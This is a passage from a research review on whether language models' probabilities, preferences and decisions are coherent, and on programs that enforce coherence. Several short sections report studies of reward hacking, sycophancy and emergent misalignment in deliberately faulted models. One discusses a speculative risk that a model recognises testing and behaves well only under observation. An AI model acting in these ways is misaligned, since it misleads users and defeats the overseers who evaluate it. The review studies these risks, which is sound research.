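A large residual is a useful warning that a model's direct answer may be far from the truth. When the residual was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the residual was at most 0.1. This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. But the residual doesn't show which answer is closer. Across all items, the calculated answer was closer than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two answers were far apart, the calculated one was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

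The estimates of persistent error come from a small sample of 57 items, and the models ran at different reasoning settings. Every item also had a correct numerical answer, at least in the program that generated it, whereas many questions that people ask a forecaster have no answer that anyone could calculate.

### Vaguer questions

The good results on simple sums don't extend to vaguer questions, at least for slightly older models. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday situations, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar, to 16 models. They asked separately for the percentage chance of success and of failure. For 14 models, the two answers added up to between 104.2 and 116.6 on average, instead of 100. The averages for the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 94.9 and 92.3.

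When the scenario stated the probability, the same models repeated it correctly and this bias disappeared. The models could handle the arithmetic of negation but did not apply it when they had to judge the probability themselves. Potash's models were newer and could reason at length, so they might do better on these scenarios too. An average total near 100 would not prove this, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5.4's totals averaged 110, but it gave one student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, a total of 92.

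Cho and Koshiyama gave five models two further sets of questions. One tested the conjunction rule, that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. The other gave increasingly strong evidence for or against an outcome and tested whether the probability moved steadily in the right direction.

| Model | Conjunction errors | Reversals as evidence grew |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
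| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects violations of single-step rules more easily than violations of rules that span a series of judgments. However, the two columns measure different things. The probability axioms imply the conjunction rule, but they don't require a student's chance of passing to rise with an extra week of revision. An estimate that falls with more revision is usually bad judgment, but it doesn't by itself allow a sure loss.

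### Stated preferences

A model's preferences can be incomplete because it might not choose any of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that samples its answer can always produce something that isn't one of the options. Masking every token except those for the options prevents this, whatever the model's weights. Completeness is therefore easy to build in, but transitivity across separate choices still depends on training.

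Economists often use budgets to test whether choices are consistent. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves, again for 10. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8. No utility function under which more is better fits both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other. A standard index of consistency gives this shopper 0.8, because the conflict disappears if we count only baskets that cost at most 80% of the budget as alternatives. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than for people in similar experiments. He cautions that the tests involved two goods and few budgets, and that harder tests might reveal more conflicts.

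The evidence on broader preferences is mixed. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that models' values become more coherent as they grow. Some of those values were unappealing, so greater coherence did not make them better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later systematically varied the choices and found substantial incoherence. Andrews considers the strength of the earlier finding contested. A model can be consistent on one set of comparisons and inconsistent on another, just as it can pass every test of two bills and fail a test of three.

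Tak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Andrews reports that they found widespread violations, but far fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. This need not contradict Potash's result, because Potash studied probabilities rather than preferences and compared only models that were already reasoning. Some reasoning could help a great deal even if adding more does not.

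An agent's probabilities and choices also have to be consistent with each other. Andrews describes work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these did not fully explain the models' choices. A model could therefore have coherent probabilities and transitive preferences and still not act as if it were maximising expected utility with those probabilities. Andrews knows of no study that has tested whether a single set of probabilities and utilities can explain a language model's choices.

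### What training has changed

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set the starting point for work on forecasts. They used ten rules, including negation, paraphrase, conjunction and the law of total probability, and measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market with the model's forecasts as prices. For forecasts p and q of an event and its negation, this profit is

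−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The market measure is zero when the forecasts p and q sum to 1. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums are off by 0.1. Andrews's penalty is 0.05 in both cases. The market measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 because moving a forecast from 1% to 2% doubles the probability.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, exceeded the threshold of 0.01 on more than half of the negation and paraphrase tests and on 45% to 47% of tests of the law of total probability. These figures are now out of date, and they aren't directly comparable with Potash's, which use a different measure and much more artificial questions.

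In the 2024 study, forecasters with fewer violations overall also tended to be more accurate. Training a model for accuracy can also make it more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's violations on Paleka's tests by rewarding it for forecasting real events correctly, although the reward did not include consistency. This would be expected if better forecasts conflict less with one another. Andrews also describes work by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions and found that the improvement carried over to new tasks. Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a reward for consistency itself when training forecasters. Fine-tuning for the martingale property has also reduced the drift in repeated answers.

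Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also make coherence worse. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training, using the totals for success and failure.

| Model | Average total before | Average total after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6 | 118.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9 | 112.2 |

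The totals fell in all five Qwen models tested and rose in all four Llama models. The untrained version of Llama-3.1-70B gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so its figures are less certain. But the general result is clear enough. Training aimed at helpfulness moved the totals by 9 points or more in each of these four models, sometimes towards coherence and sometimes away from it.

Making answers more consistent with one rule doesn't necessarily make them more consistent with another. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on a chosen rule. Violations of that rule fell, but neither consistency with other rules nor accuracy reliably improved. They corrected the answers rather than training the model, but the result is a reason to test a consistency-trained model on rules that its training did not include.

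### Consistent answers that are no better

Training for consistency can also reward useless answers. "It is too early to tell" contradicts almost nothing, so a model could satisfy φ by giving that answer every time. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes Paleka's tests for negation, paraphrase and the law of total probability. Andrews's penalty would apply to this forecaster when exactly one of three outcomes must happen, because its answers would sum to 1.5 instead of 1. But a model that takes all its answers from one arbitrary probability distribution would pass any test of coherence.

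Pres and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They also warn that consistency could make a model rigid in tasks where the right answer depends on context. A built-in rule doesn't create the same pressure towards vagueness. In the design that reports p and 1 − p, the two probabilities sum to one whether the forecast is bold or vague, so only accuracy can make one forecast better than the other.

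The effect of training also depends on which related questions it compares. Suppose a model is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with whatever the user believes. If training compares a question with and without the user's opinion, the model has to stop letting the opinion change its answer. If training instead compares two paraphrases that both contain the opinion, a model that agrees with the user both times is already consistent.

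Consistency training can strengthen some of a model's faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied it to models that they had deliberately given various faults. It reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. But it increased other faults, especially sycophancy. They explain that the effect depends on which behaviours stay the same when the training changes the inputs. The faults were artificial, so models with naturally occurring faults may respond differently. Many of the results also relied on language models as judges.

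Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative risk. Training a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour in many situations may lead it to form a stable representation of itself. This could help it recognise when people are testing it, and it could then behave consistently well under observation while pursuing other aims elsewhere. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report such aims, and that deception would be harder to keep up across many checks. They offer no experiment to settle the matter, and their reply depends on the checks covering situations in which the model thinks nobody is watching.

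Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and searching again for harmful behaviour afterwards, especially if the model's size has changed.

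## Learned models inside a coherent procedure

A developer who can't rely on training to make a language model's answers agree with each other can leave the model unchanged and put a program around it. The program might correct the model's answers, have the model write one small probability model that answers every question, or average over possible explanations. All three approaches still depend on the language model to interpret words.

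### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

The simplest correction takes a list of probabilities for a set of claims, along with the logical relations between the claims, and returns the closest list that obeys the probability axioms. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.6. The two must sum to 1, so the program subtracts half the excess of 0.3 from each, which gives the closest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45.

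This projection lowers the total squared error by 0.045 whatever the weather, because both possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on the line and the correction moves the forecast at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to either truth is the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance along the line to that truth. The correction removes the first part, which is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. With more claims, the error falls by at least the squared distance the forecast moves.

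Dividing both numbers by their sum doesn't guarantee an improvement. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.75 and 0.25, and if it rains the error rises from 0.10 to 0.125. The projection gives 0.8 and 0.2, with an error of 0.08.

The size of the correction also measures how much an opponent could win. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a 2015 proof by De Bona and Finger that the smallest total adjustment equals the largest sure loss when each bet has a maximum stake. For the rain forecasts, the adjustments sum to 0.30, which is what an opponent wins with one ticket on each claim.

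*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' probabilities for pairs of related statements were almost never exactly coherent but typically needed only modest adjustments to become so. Such adjustments guarantee only a small gain in accuracy. For example, adjusting every probability by 0.05 guarantees a reduction of only 0.0025 in the mean squared error.

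The guarantee covers only answers that the program corrects together. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects each answer against related questions. Suppose the underlying model gives a question a probability of 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. The system compares 0.5 with 0.6 to answer the first question and 0.6 with 0.7 to answer the second, so its answers are about 0.55 and 0.65, which are still 0.1 apart.

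Applying the correction again to the corrected answers reduced violations further in tests, most for negation. This may be because the negation of a negation is the original question, so a question and its negation form the same pair whichever one comes first. But each extra round doubles the number of queries, so four rounds take 16. The alternative is to collect all the questions first and correct their answers in one step, which can be hard to compute when the claims have complicated logical relations.

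### Reconciling answers with a solver

Correcting yes-or-no answers means finding the set of changes with the lowest total weight that makes the answers logically consistent. A MaxSAT solver is a program that satisfies as much of a weighted list of logical rules as it can, which makes it suited to this search.

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, built such a system, called ConCoRD. For each question in a batch, a language model generates several answers with probabilities. A second learned model predicts, for pairs of answers, whether one implies or contradicts the other. The solver then looks for the combination of answers, one per question, with the highest score. The score is the product of the chosen answers' odds, reduced for every relation that the combination breaks.

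In one of the paper's examples, the model's most probable answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 for Georgia, and that the second model assigns a 95% probability to the two Tbilisi answers contradicting each other. Keeping both answers gives a score of 1.5 × 9 × 0.05 = 0.675, while changing the first to Kabul gives 0.67 × 9 ≈ 6, so the solver chooses Kabul. If the second model assigned only 50%, keeping both would score 6.75 and the contradiction would remain.

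ConCoRD therefore reduces contradictions without ruling them out. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on simple questions, such as whether a lion can drink liquids, with two sizes of a question-answering model called Macaw. For the smaller model, the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from 83.5% to 92.0%, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.831 to 0.914. For the larger model, the share rose from 87.1% to 94.7% and F1 from 0.855 to 0.931. Using the dataset's own rules instead of the guessed relations gave lower F1 scores, 0.862 for the smaller model and 0.905 for the larger. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from the second model's knowledge rather than consistency itself.

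*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) has the model supply the rules as well. Its system, REFLEX, prompts the model for reasons why each possible answer might be true, then checks whether the model rates each reason as true and whether the reasons support the answer. It repeats this for the reasons themselves, producing a network of more than 350 statements per question on average. A solver then changes conflicting beliefs so that the total penalty is as low as possible. In one example, the model rated as true that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, with more confidence in the claim about spiders. The solver rejected that claim, partly because it conflicted with other beliefs in the network. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall.

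A more recent system can check answers against a shared set of facts. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) introduces 390 case files about matters such as schedules and access rules, each with several linked questions. The model classifies each statement as following from the file, contradicting it or unknown, and translates its answer into logic. A solver checks whether the answer is compatible with the file and the earlier answers, and if it isn't, identifies a group of answers that conflict. The model has two attempts to repair the conflict. If both fail, the program changes the latest answer to "unknown".

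The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1. A set of answers to a group of questions is consistent if the answers can all be true together.

| Method | Correct answers | Consistent sets | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

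Voting gave the most accurate answers but made the sets only slightly more consistent, because it treats each question separately. Across five models, checking and repair raised the share of consistent sets from 52% to 91% on average, and accuracy from 77% to 81%.

The check misses wrong answers of "unknown", because they add nothing to the solver's list and so can't cause a conflict. If a file states that every manager has a key and that Ann is a manager, the system can answer "unknown" to "Does Ann have a key?" and still pass. A model that always answered "unknown" would be perfectly consistent. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 16% and 19% in the two models for which they give figures, so a rise in these answers doesn't explain the improvement.

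### One explicit model behind every answer

A program can compute answers instead of repairing them. The language model reads the question and writes down one model, proposing its variables, the links between them and the numbers. A probabilistic program, which includes random steps with stated probabilities, then calculates all the answers from that model.

Suppose someone asks whether tomorrow's ferry will sail. The language model proposes a 0.2 chance of a storm and, independently, a 0.1 chance of a strike. It adds that a strike always cancels the ferry, a storm without a strike cancels it half the time, and otherwise the chance of cancellation is 0.05. The program calculates

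P(cancelled) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.226

The ferry therefore sails with probability 0.774. If the user learns that the ferry is cancelled, the probability of a storm rises from 0.2 to 0.49. If the user then learns that there is a strike, it falls back to 0.2, because the strike fully explains the cancellation. These answers are coherent because they all come from one joint distribution over three variables, and they would be coherent even if the language model's numbers were random.

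The method's weak point is the probabilistic model that the language model proposes. The proposed model may wrongly treat strikes and storms as independent, or leave out the most likely cause of cancellation, such as engine trouble. The program also ignores any probability of cancellation that the language model would have given if asked directly, such as 0.35, even though that number might be more accurate. In Potash's tests, when a language model's direct answer was far from the one calculated from its components, which was closer to the truth depended on the language model.

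The probabilities can also come from a language model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent text. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) imposed the axioms of probability on embeddings and obtained coherent probabilities for events. The models that made more coherent judgments in text also yielded better probabilities from their embeddings. The paper suggests that models may lose useful information when they write their probabilities as text.

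### Ten imagined worlds

The simplest explicit model is a fixed list of imagined worlds. The language model writes ten descriptions of how tomorrow might go, and the program calculates every probability by counting the worlds in which an event happens. Suppose there is a storm in worlds 1, 2 and 3, a strike in worlds 3 and 4, and a cancelled ferry in worlds 1, 3 and 4. A storm then has probability 0.3 and a strike 0.2. Both happen only in world 3, so "storm and strike" has probability 0.1 and "storm or strike" 0.4. The ferry is cancelled in two of the three stormy worlds, so the probability of cancellation given a storm is 2/3.

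The counts are coherent for every combination of claims. "Not" selects the worlds in which a claim is false, "and" selects the worlds in which both claims are true, and "or" selects the worlds in which at least one is true.

The method is crude, however. With ten worlds, unconditional probabilities come in steps of 0.1, and an event that happens in none of the worlds gets probability zero. If the ferry never runs aground in them, a system that used its probabilities as prices would give away tickets that pay 1 if the ferry runs aground. The system could only lose from this, but the loss isn't certain, so giving the tickets away doesn't violate coherence. The system also couldn't answer any question that begins "If the ferry runs aground", because it would have to divide by zero. An event with a true probability of 0.02 has an 82% chance of being absent from ten worlds, even if the worlds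 are independent draws from the correct distribution. A thousand worlds would allow steps of 0.001, but the model would have to judge each new claim in a hundred times as many worlds.

The system must use the same list of sampled worlds for every question, so that the probabilities of an event and its negation always sum to exactly one. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster that samples worlds and reports how often an event occurs. They use it to decide how large a violation is compared with random noise. If such a forecaster drew ten new worlds for each question, an event with a probability of 0.3 might come out as 0.3 and its negation as 0.9. The standard deviation of their sum would be about 0.2.

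This assumes that the program, not the language model, handles the logic. If the language model judges "There is a storm" and "There is no storm" separately in each world, it might accept both in world 2, which would give them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. The program can prevent this by asking only about basic claims and working out "not", "and" and "or" itself, as it can with the events in Andrews's test. But it can't detect that "The sea is calm" conflicts with "There is a storm" unless it is given that rule.

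### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design called Scientist AI. It is meant to forecast events, including the effects of its own answers, without having goals. The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiments.

The system first turns its training text into statements that are either true or false, separating what someone said from what is the case. For example, "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth accelerates upward" can enter the data as a fact, while "The Earth accelerates upward" becomes a latent statement, whose truth the system has to infer.

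A neural network called the Predictor gives a probability for any statement y in a given context. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating a broad range of possible causal models of the world on the data. The Predictor can estimate the probability of y directly, or a second learned model, the Explainer, can first propose latent statements that bear on the question. In that case, the system repeatedly draws truth values for these statements from the Predictor's probabilities, uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of y given each draw, and averages the results. With many draws, the average approaches the value that the law of total probability gives for the Predictor's probabilities.

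Suppose three papers report that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer proposes that all three used the same faulty data. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It gives the drug a 0.2 chance of working if the data are faulty and 0.9 if they aren't. The overall probability that the drug works is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69.

The averaging doesn't make the system coherent. Suppose the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to "The drug does not work" if the data are faulty and 0.2 if they aren't. The averaged probability that the drug does not work is then 0.38, and the two averages sum to 1.07. They exceed 1 because, if the data aren't faulty, the Predictor assigns 0.9 to the drug working and 0.2 to it not working, and averaging doesn't remove the excess. The Predictor's direct estimate that the drug works could also differ from the averaged 0.69.

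The training objective is meant to remove such conflicts by penalizing inconsistent probabilities. But Bengio and colleagues write that in practice the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", so some conflicts will remain. The table shows what supports each of the main properties.

| Property | Support |
|---|---|
| The averaged answer is the mean of the Predictor's answers in the sampled cases | calculation |
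| A claim and its negation have probabilities that sum to one | training |
| Direct and averaged answers agree | training |
| The Predictor is rarely confident where the posterior isn't | proof, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
| Observable statements that follow from the data get the right answer in the limit | proof, if the objective, data and computing power are adequate |
| The Predictor understands statements as people intend them | assumption |
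| Training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor | proof, if training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors too strongly |

The proof about confidence is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption. Bengio and colleagues assume that, on the questions people ask after training, differences above any fixed size between the Predictor and the posterior become arbitrarily rare as training continues. A failure occurs when, for example, the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 and the posterior gives it less than 0.90. The two then differ by more than 0.05, so failures must become rare too.

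Convergence in turn requires an objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior. The paper states this requirement, along with requirements for the program that turns text into statements, but constructs neither the objective nor the program. The posterior itself could be wrong if the data are poor or the starting assumptions are bad.

The safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error under random initialization, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The theorem doesn't establish that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a Predictor could cause a serious disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across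 many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

Penalizing inconsistency could help here, because a false answer about one danger would tend to conflict with answers to related questions. But a Predictor that took all its answers from one false account of the world would avoid these conflicts, so the objective would have to penalize that account for explaining the data poorly.

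### Interpreting words remains a learned skill

All these procedures can compute exact consequences of a mistaken interpretation. Salla and colleagues checked manually how well the language model translated its answers into logic, and found that 91% to 95% of translations were correct, depending on the subject. If the rate is 93% and errors are independent, all five translations in a typical set are correct only about 70% of the time. They report that the errors they found made the system fall back on "unknown", which limits the harm but leaves the question unanswered.

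Some mistranslations can be detected because they create contradictions. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a language model trained to write problems for a logic solver. Before this training, the model added a rule that wasn't in one puzzle, that nothing can be more than one of a rabbit, a squirrel and a turtle, and wrongly concluded that the statement in question was false. After training, the model found that both the statement and its negation contradicted the premises, inferred that its own rules were wrong, and went on to find the right answer. This check would miss a wrong rule that doesn't create a contradiction.

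Separate sessions can also build different models. REFLEX makes a new network of beliefs for each question, so the solver could reject a belief in one network and keep it in another. One session might imagine ten worlds, three of them with storms, while another imagines ten worlds, four of them with storms. Each session is coherent, but if both buy and sell tickets at their own prices, an opponent can buy a storm ticket from the first for 0.30 and sell one to the second for 0.40. Whoever runs both sessions loses 0.10 whatever the weather. Andrews tests coherence only within a fixed role, since it isn't clear that a model playing different roles should give the same probabilities, but that reason doesn't apply to two sessions with the same role and the same evidence.

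Storing one model and using it in every session would prevent this loss. The program could also add variables without changing the model's earlier answers, as long as it gives each new variable's probability for every combination of the old ones. If it added delay to the ferry model, for example, the language model would estimate the chance of a delay for each combination of storm, strike and cancellation. The probabilities of delay and no delay sum to one in each case, so the chance of cancellation stays at 0.226. For the same reason, adding variables this way will not correct 0.226 if it was a bad estimate.

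## Which coherence properties an advanced agent could have by construction

A program that computes every answer from one stored probability model can keep its answers coherent. An agent also has to make choices, revise its beliefs and carry out plans, and coherence can fail separately in each. The table gives a simple design for each of eight properties.

| Property | Design | Scope | Cost | What remains learned |
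|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized beliefs over listed options | softmax over the list, or one joint distribution | the listed options or variables | the number of combinations grows quickly | the list and the probabilities |
| Transitive and complete choice | one score per option, highest score wins | the descriptions that get scores | the agent cannot represent cycles or gaps | the scores |
| Independence | a program adds up probability times utility | gambles with listed prizes and probabilities | someone must list them | the utilities and probabilities |
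| Updating by Bayes' rule | condition one stored joint distribution | evidence about its variables | slow in general, and can't repair a bad model | the distribution and the reading of evidence |
| Steady plans | fixed utilities, Bayesian updating, full search | the situations the plan covers | search grows quickly, and values can't change | the utilities and forecasts |
| Indifference to description | translate into a standard form before scoring | wordings that get the same form | may erase real differences | the translator |
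| Logical consistency over all claims | a fixed list of imagined worlds | claims a program can evaluate in them | crude probabilities | the worlds and the meanings of words |
| Agreement of stated beliefs and actions | a program computes the action from the stated probability | decisions made by the program | ignores what the model knows but did not state | the probability and the stakes |

### Beliefs and evidence

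Normalized beliefs are the easiest to guarantee. Bayes' rule is harder, because it relates beliefs at different times. After an agent learns E, its probability for a claim must equal its old probability for the claim and E together, divided by its old probability for E. An agent that stores one joint distribution and conditions it on everything learned so far obeys this rule whatever its weights are.

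A guarantee of Bayesian updating covers only evidence that the agent's stored variables can express. Suppose an agent's model covers storms, strikes and cancelled ferries, and the agent then reads that the ferry company has gone bankrupt. It can ignore the news or rebuild its model. Rebuilding isn't conditioning, so a strict guarantee would prevent the agent from repairing a model that left out something important. A sensible designer would allow exceptions, and the agent would probably have to learn when to make them.

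Because exact inference can take too much computation, nobody has a practical design that guarantees useful, logically consistent beliefs about every claim in a rich language. A realistic agent could be exactly coherent about a declared set of variables and roughly coherent about everything else.

### Gambles and plans

One score per option guarantees transitive choice, as it does for reward models, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose a network reads the description of a whole gamble and gives it a score:

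- $2,400 for certain: 10
- a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing: 9
- a 33% chance of $2,500: 8
- a 34% chance of $2,400: 7

These scores give a transitive order, but no utilities for the three sums of money can produce it. If the network scores only the sums and a program computes the expected utilities, the first option beats the second by

0.34u($2,400) − 0.33u($2,500) − 0.01u($0)

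and the fourth beats the third by exactly the same amount. The agent must therefore favour both the first and the fourth, or neither. This works for any weights, but the program needs a list of prizes and probabilities, which real decisions rarely supply.

An agent can also choose coherently every day and still fail to keep to a plan. Suppose it divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until the reward arrives. Offered 10 in 30 days or 12 in 31 days, it compares 10/31 with 12/32 and plans to take the 12. Thirty days later it compares 10/1 with 12/2 and takes the 10.

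Fixed utilities and Bayesian updating prevent such reversals if the agent also searches through all its possible plans. The value of a plan is

Σ P(e) × (expected utility of what the plan does after e)

summed over everything e that the agent might observe next. Each term depends only on what the plan does after that observation, so the best plan contains the best continuation in every case that has positive probability. When the agent recalculates later, it finds nothing better. An agent that searches only three steps ahead lacks this guarantee, because each new step may reveal a consequence that it had not considered.

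### One outcome with two descriptions

Suppose an agent always picks the option with the highest utility, measured in dollars. For a delivery contract, its network assigns a utility of $5 to "10 of 100 parcels arrive late" and $6 to "90 of 100 parcels arrive on time", even though both describe the same outcome.

The agent holds the contract under the first description. A trader offers it the contract under the second description for $0.90. The agent compares 6 − 0.90 = 5.10 with 5 and accepts, paying $0.90 for a contract it already had. It would have paid any price up to $1.

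The agent's choices are transitive over descriptions but not over outcomes, as with a reward model that scores paraphrases differently. The agent loses money only once unless something, such as a program that summarizes its memory, restores the old description and lets the trader repeat the sale.

A developer could average the scores, so that both descriptions get 5.5. This guarantees that the two listed wordings get the same score for any weights, but a third wording might still score 7. Translating every contract into counts of late and on-time parcels would cover more wordings, as long as the translation is correct.

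Some models have learned to treat equivalent descriptions alike, at least in simple decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) presented decisions in three forms with equivalent payoffs. One form gave a probability threshold above which the model should act, another gave the costs of the two possible errors, and the third offered a bet. For example, a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the chance of winning exceeds 10%. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect. Smolin and Wilder note that caution about bets could reflect risk aversion, so it isn't necessarily an error.

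### Stated beliefs and actions

A model might state a probability and then act as if it believed something else. A program can rule this out for decisions with two actions and known costs. If acting unnecessarily costs c₁ and failing to act when needed costs c₂, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability p that action is needed exceeds

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

In an example from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or about 0.09. If a model gives dropout a probability of 0.2 and does nothing, its expected cost is 200, compared with 80 for offering support.

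When six small language models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond what random variation would explain, although the evidence was the same.

Training helped, but the gains did not fully transfer to unfamiliar forms of payoff. With a short answer format, the trained models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when the payoffs were in an unfamiliar form. Training them to write out the calculation cut errors on familiar forms to under 2% for three models, but on unfamiliar forms three of the six did worse than they had with written reasoning before training.

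A program that compares p with the threshold never makes this mistake, but something has to extract the costs from the text and detect whether one is missing. Without training or written reasoning, the models identified which costs were present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases.

A mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions can also be hard to see when nobody knows what the model is trying to achieve. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't assume any particular utilities. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of having a disease. If that probability reflects all the information the model uses, knowing which patients it diagnoses shouldn't help us predict who is ill. If half of those it diagnoses are ill, compared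 with a fifth of the others, its decisions reflect information that the 0.3 left out.

Researchers tested GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, asking for the probability of illness and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried information that was missing from the stated probabilities. Using the decision along with the stated probability to predict illness reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three, though two of those three smaller averages were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

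Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that capable models have small mismatches. They asked models for 16 judgments and decisions about each case in kidney-disease screening, a hidden-role game, and forecasts of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the model's other answers combined.

Forcing an agent's decisions to agree with its stated probabilities could therefore make the decisions worse. If a program based Llama's diagnoses only on its stated probabilities, the two would always agree, but the program would discard whatever else had informed Llama's own diagnoses and might miss more illnesses. An agent whose actions fit its beliefs can also hold beliefs that are inconsistent with each other. The models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well when Yamin and colleagues checked their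 probabilities against the law of total probability.

### Coherent parts and an incoherent whole

An advanced agent may consist of a language model, tools, a memory and several copies working at once. The agent as a whole can be incoherent even if each part is coherent.

Memory can make an agent count evidence twice. Suppose an agent gives a storm even odds, then reads a weather forecast that multiplies the odds by 4, raising the probability to 0.8. The agent saves "storm: 0.8". Later, its language model reads the note and the same forecast, treats them as separate evidence, and multiplies the odds by 4 again. The probability rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. Both updates follow Bayes' rule, but the note did not record that the 0.8 already included the forecast.

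A tool and the language model that uses it can also define an event differently. A forecasting tool might give the probability of a delay of more than fifteen minutes, while the language model uses that number as the probability of any delay. The tool's probabilities are coherent, and the language model's may be too, but the decision combines probabilities of two different events.

Copies of a model can disagree even if they have the same weights and evidence. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about a case in several different ways, then sampled several probabilities from each starting point. About half of the variation in probabilities within a case depended on the starting point. Giving copies different roles can add to the disagreement. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that giving models roles such as "economist" made their budget choices substantially less consistent.

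Averaging the copies' probabilities as a remedy can itself allow a sure loss. Suppose two copies forecast a machine test. Copy 1 assigns a probability of 0.8 to a positive result and 0.9 to a fault given a positive result. Copy 2 assigns 0.2 and 0.1, respectively.

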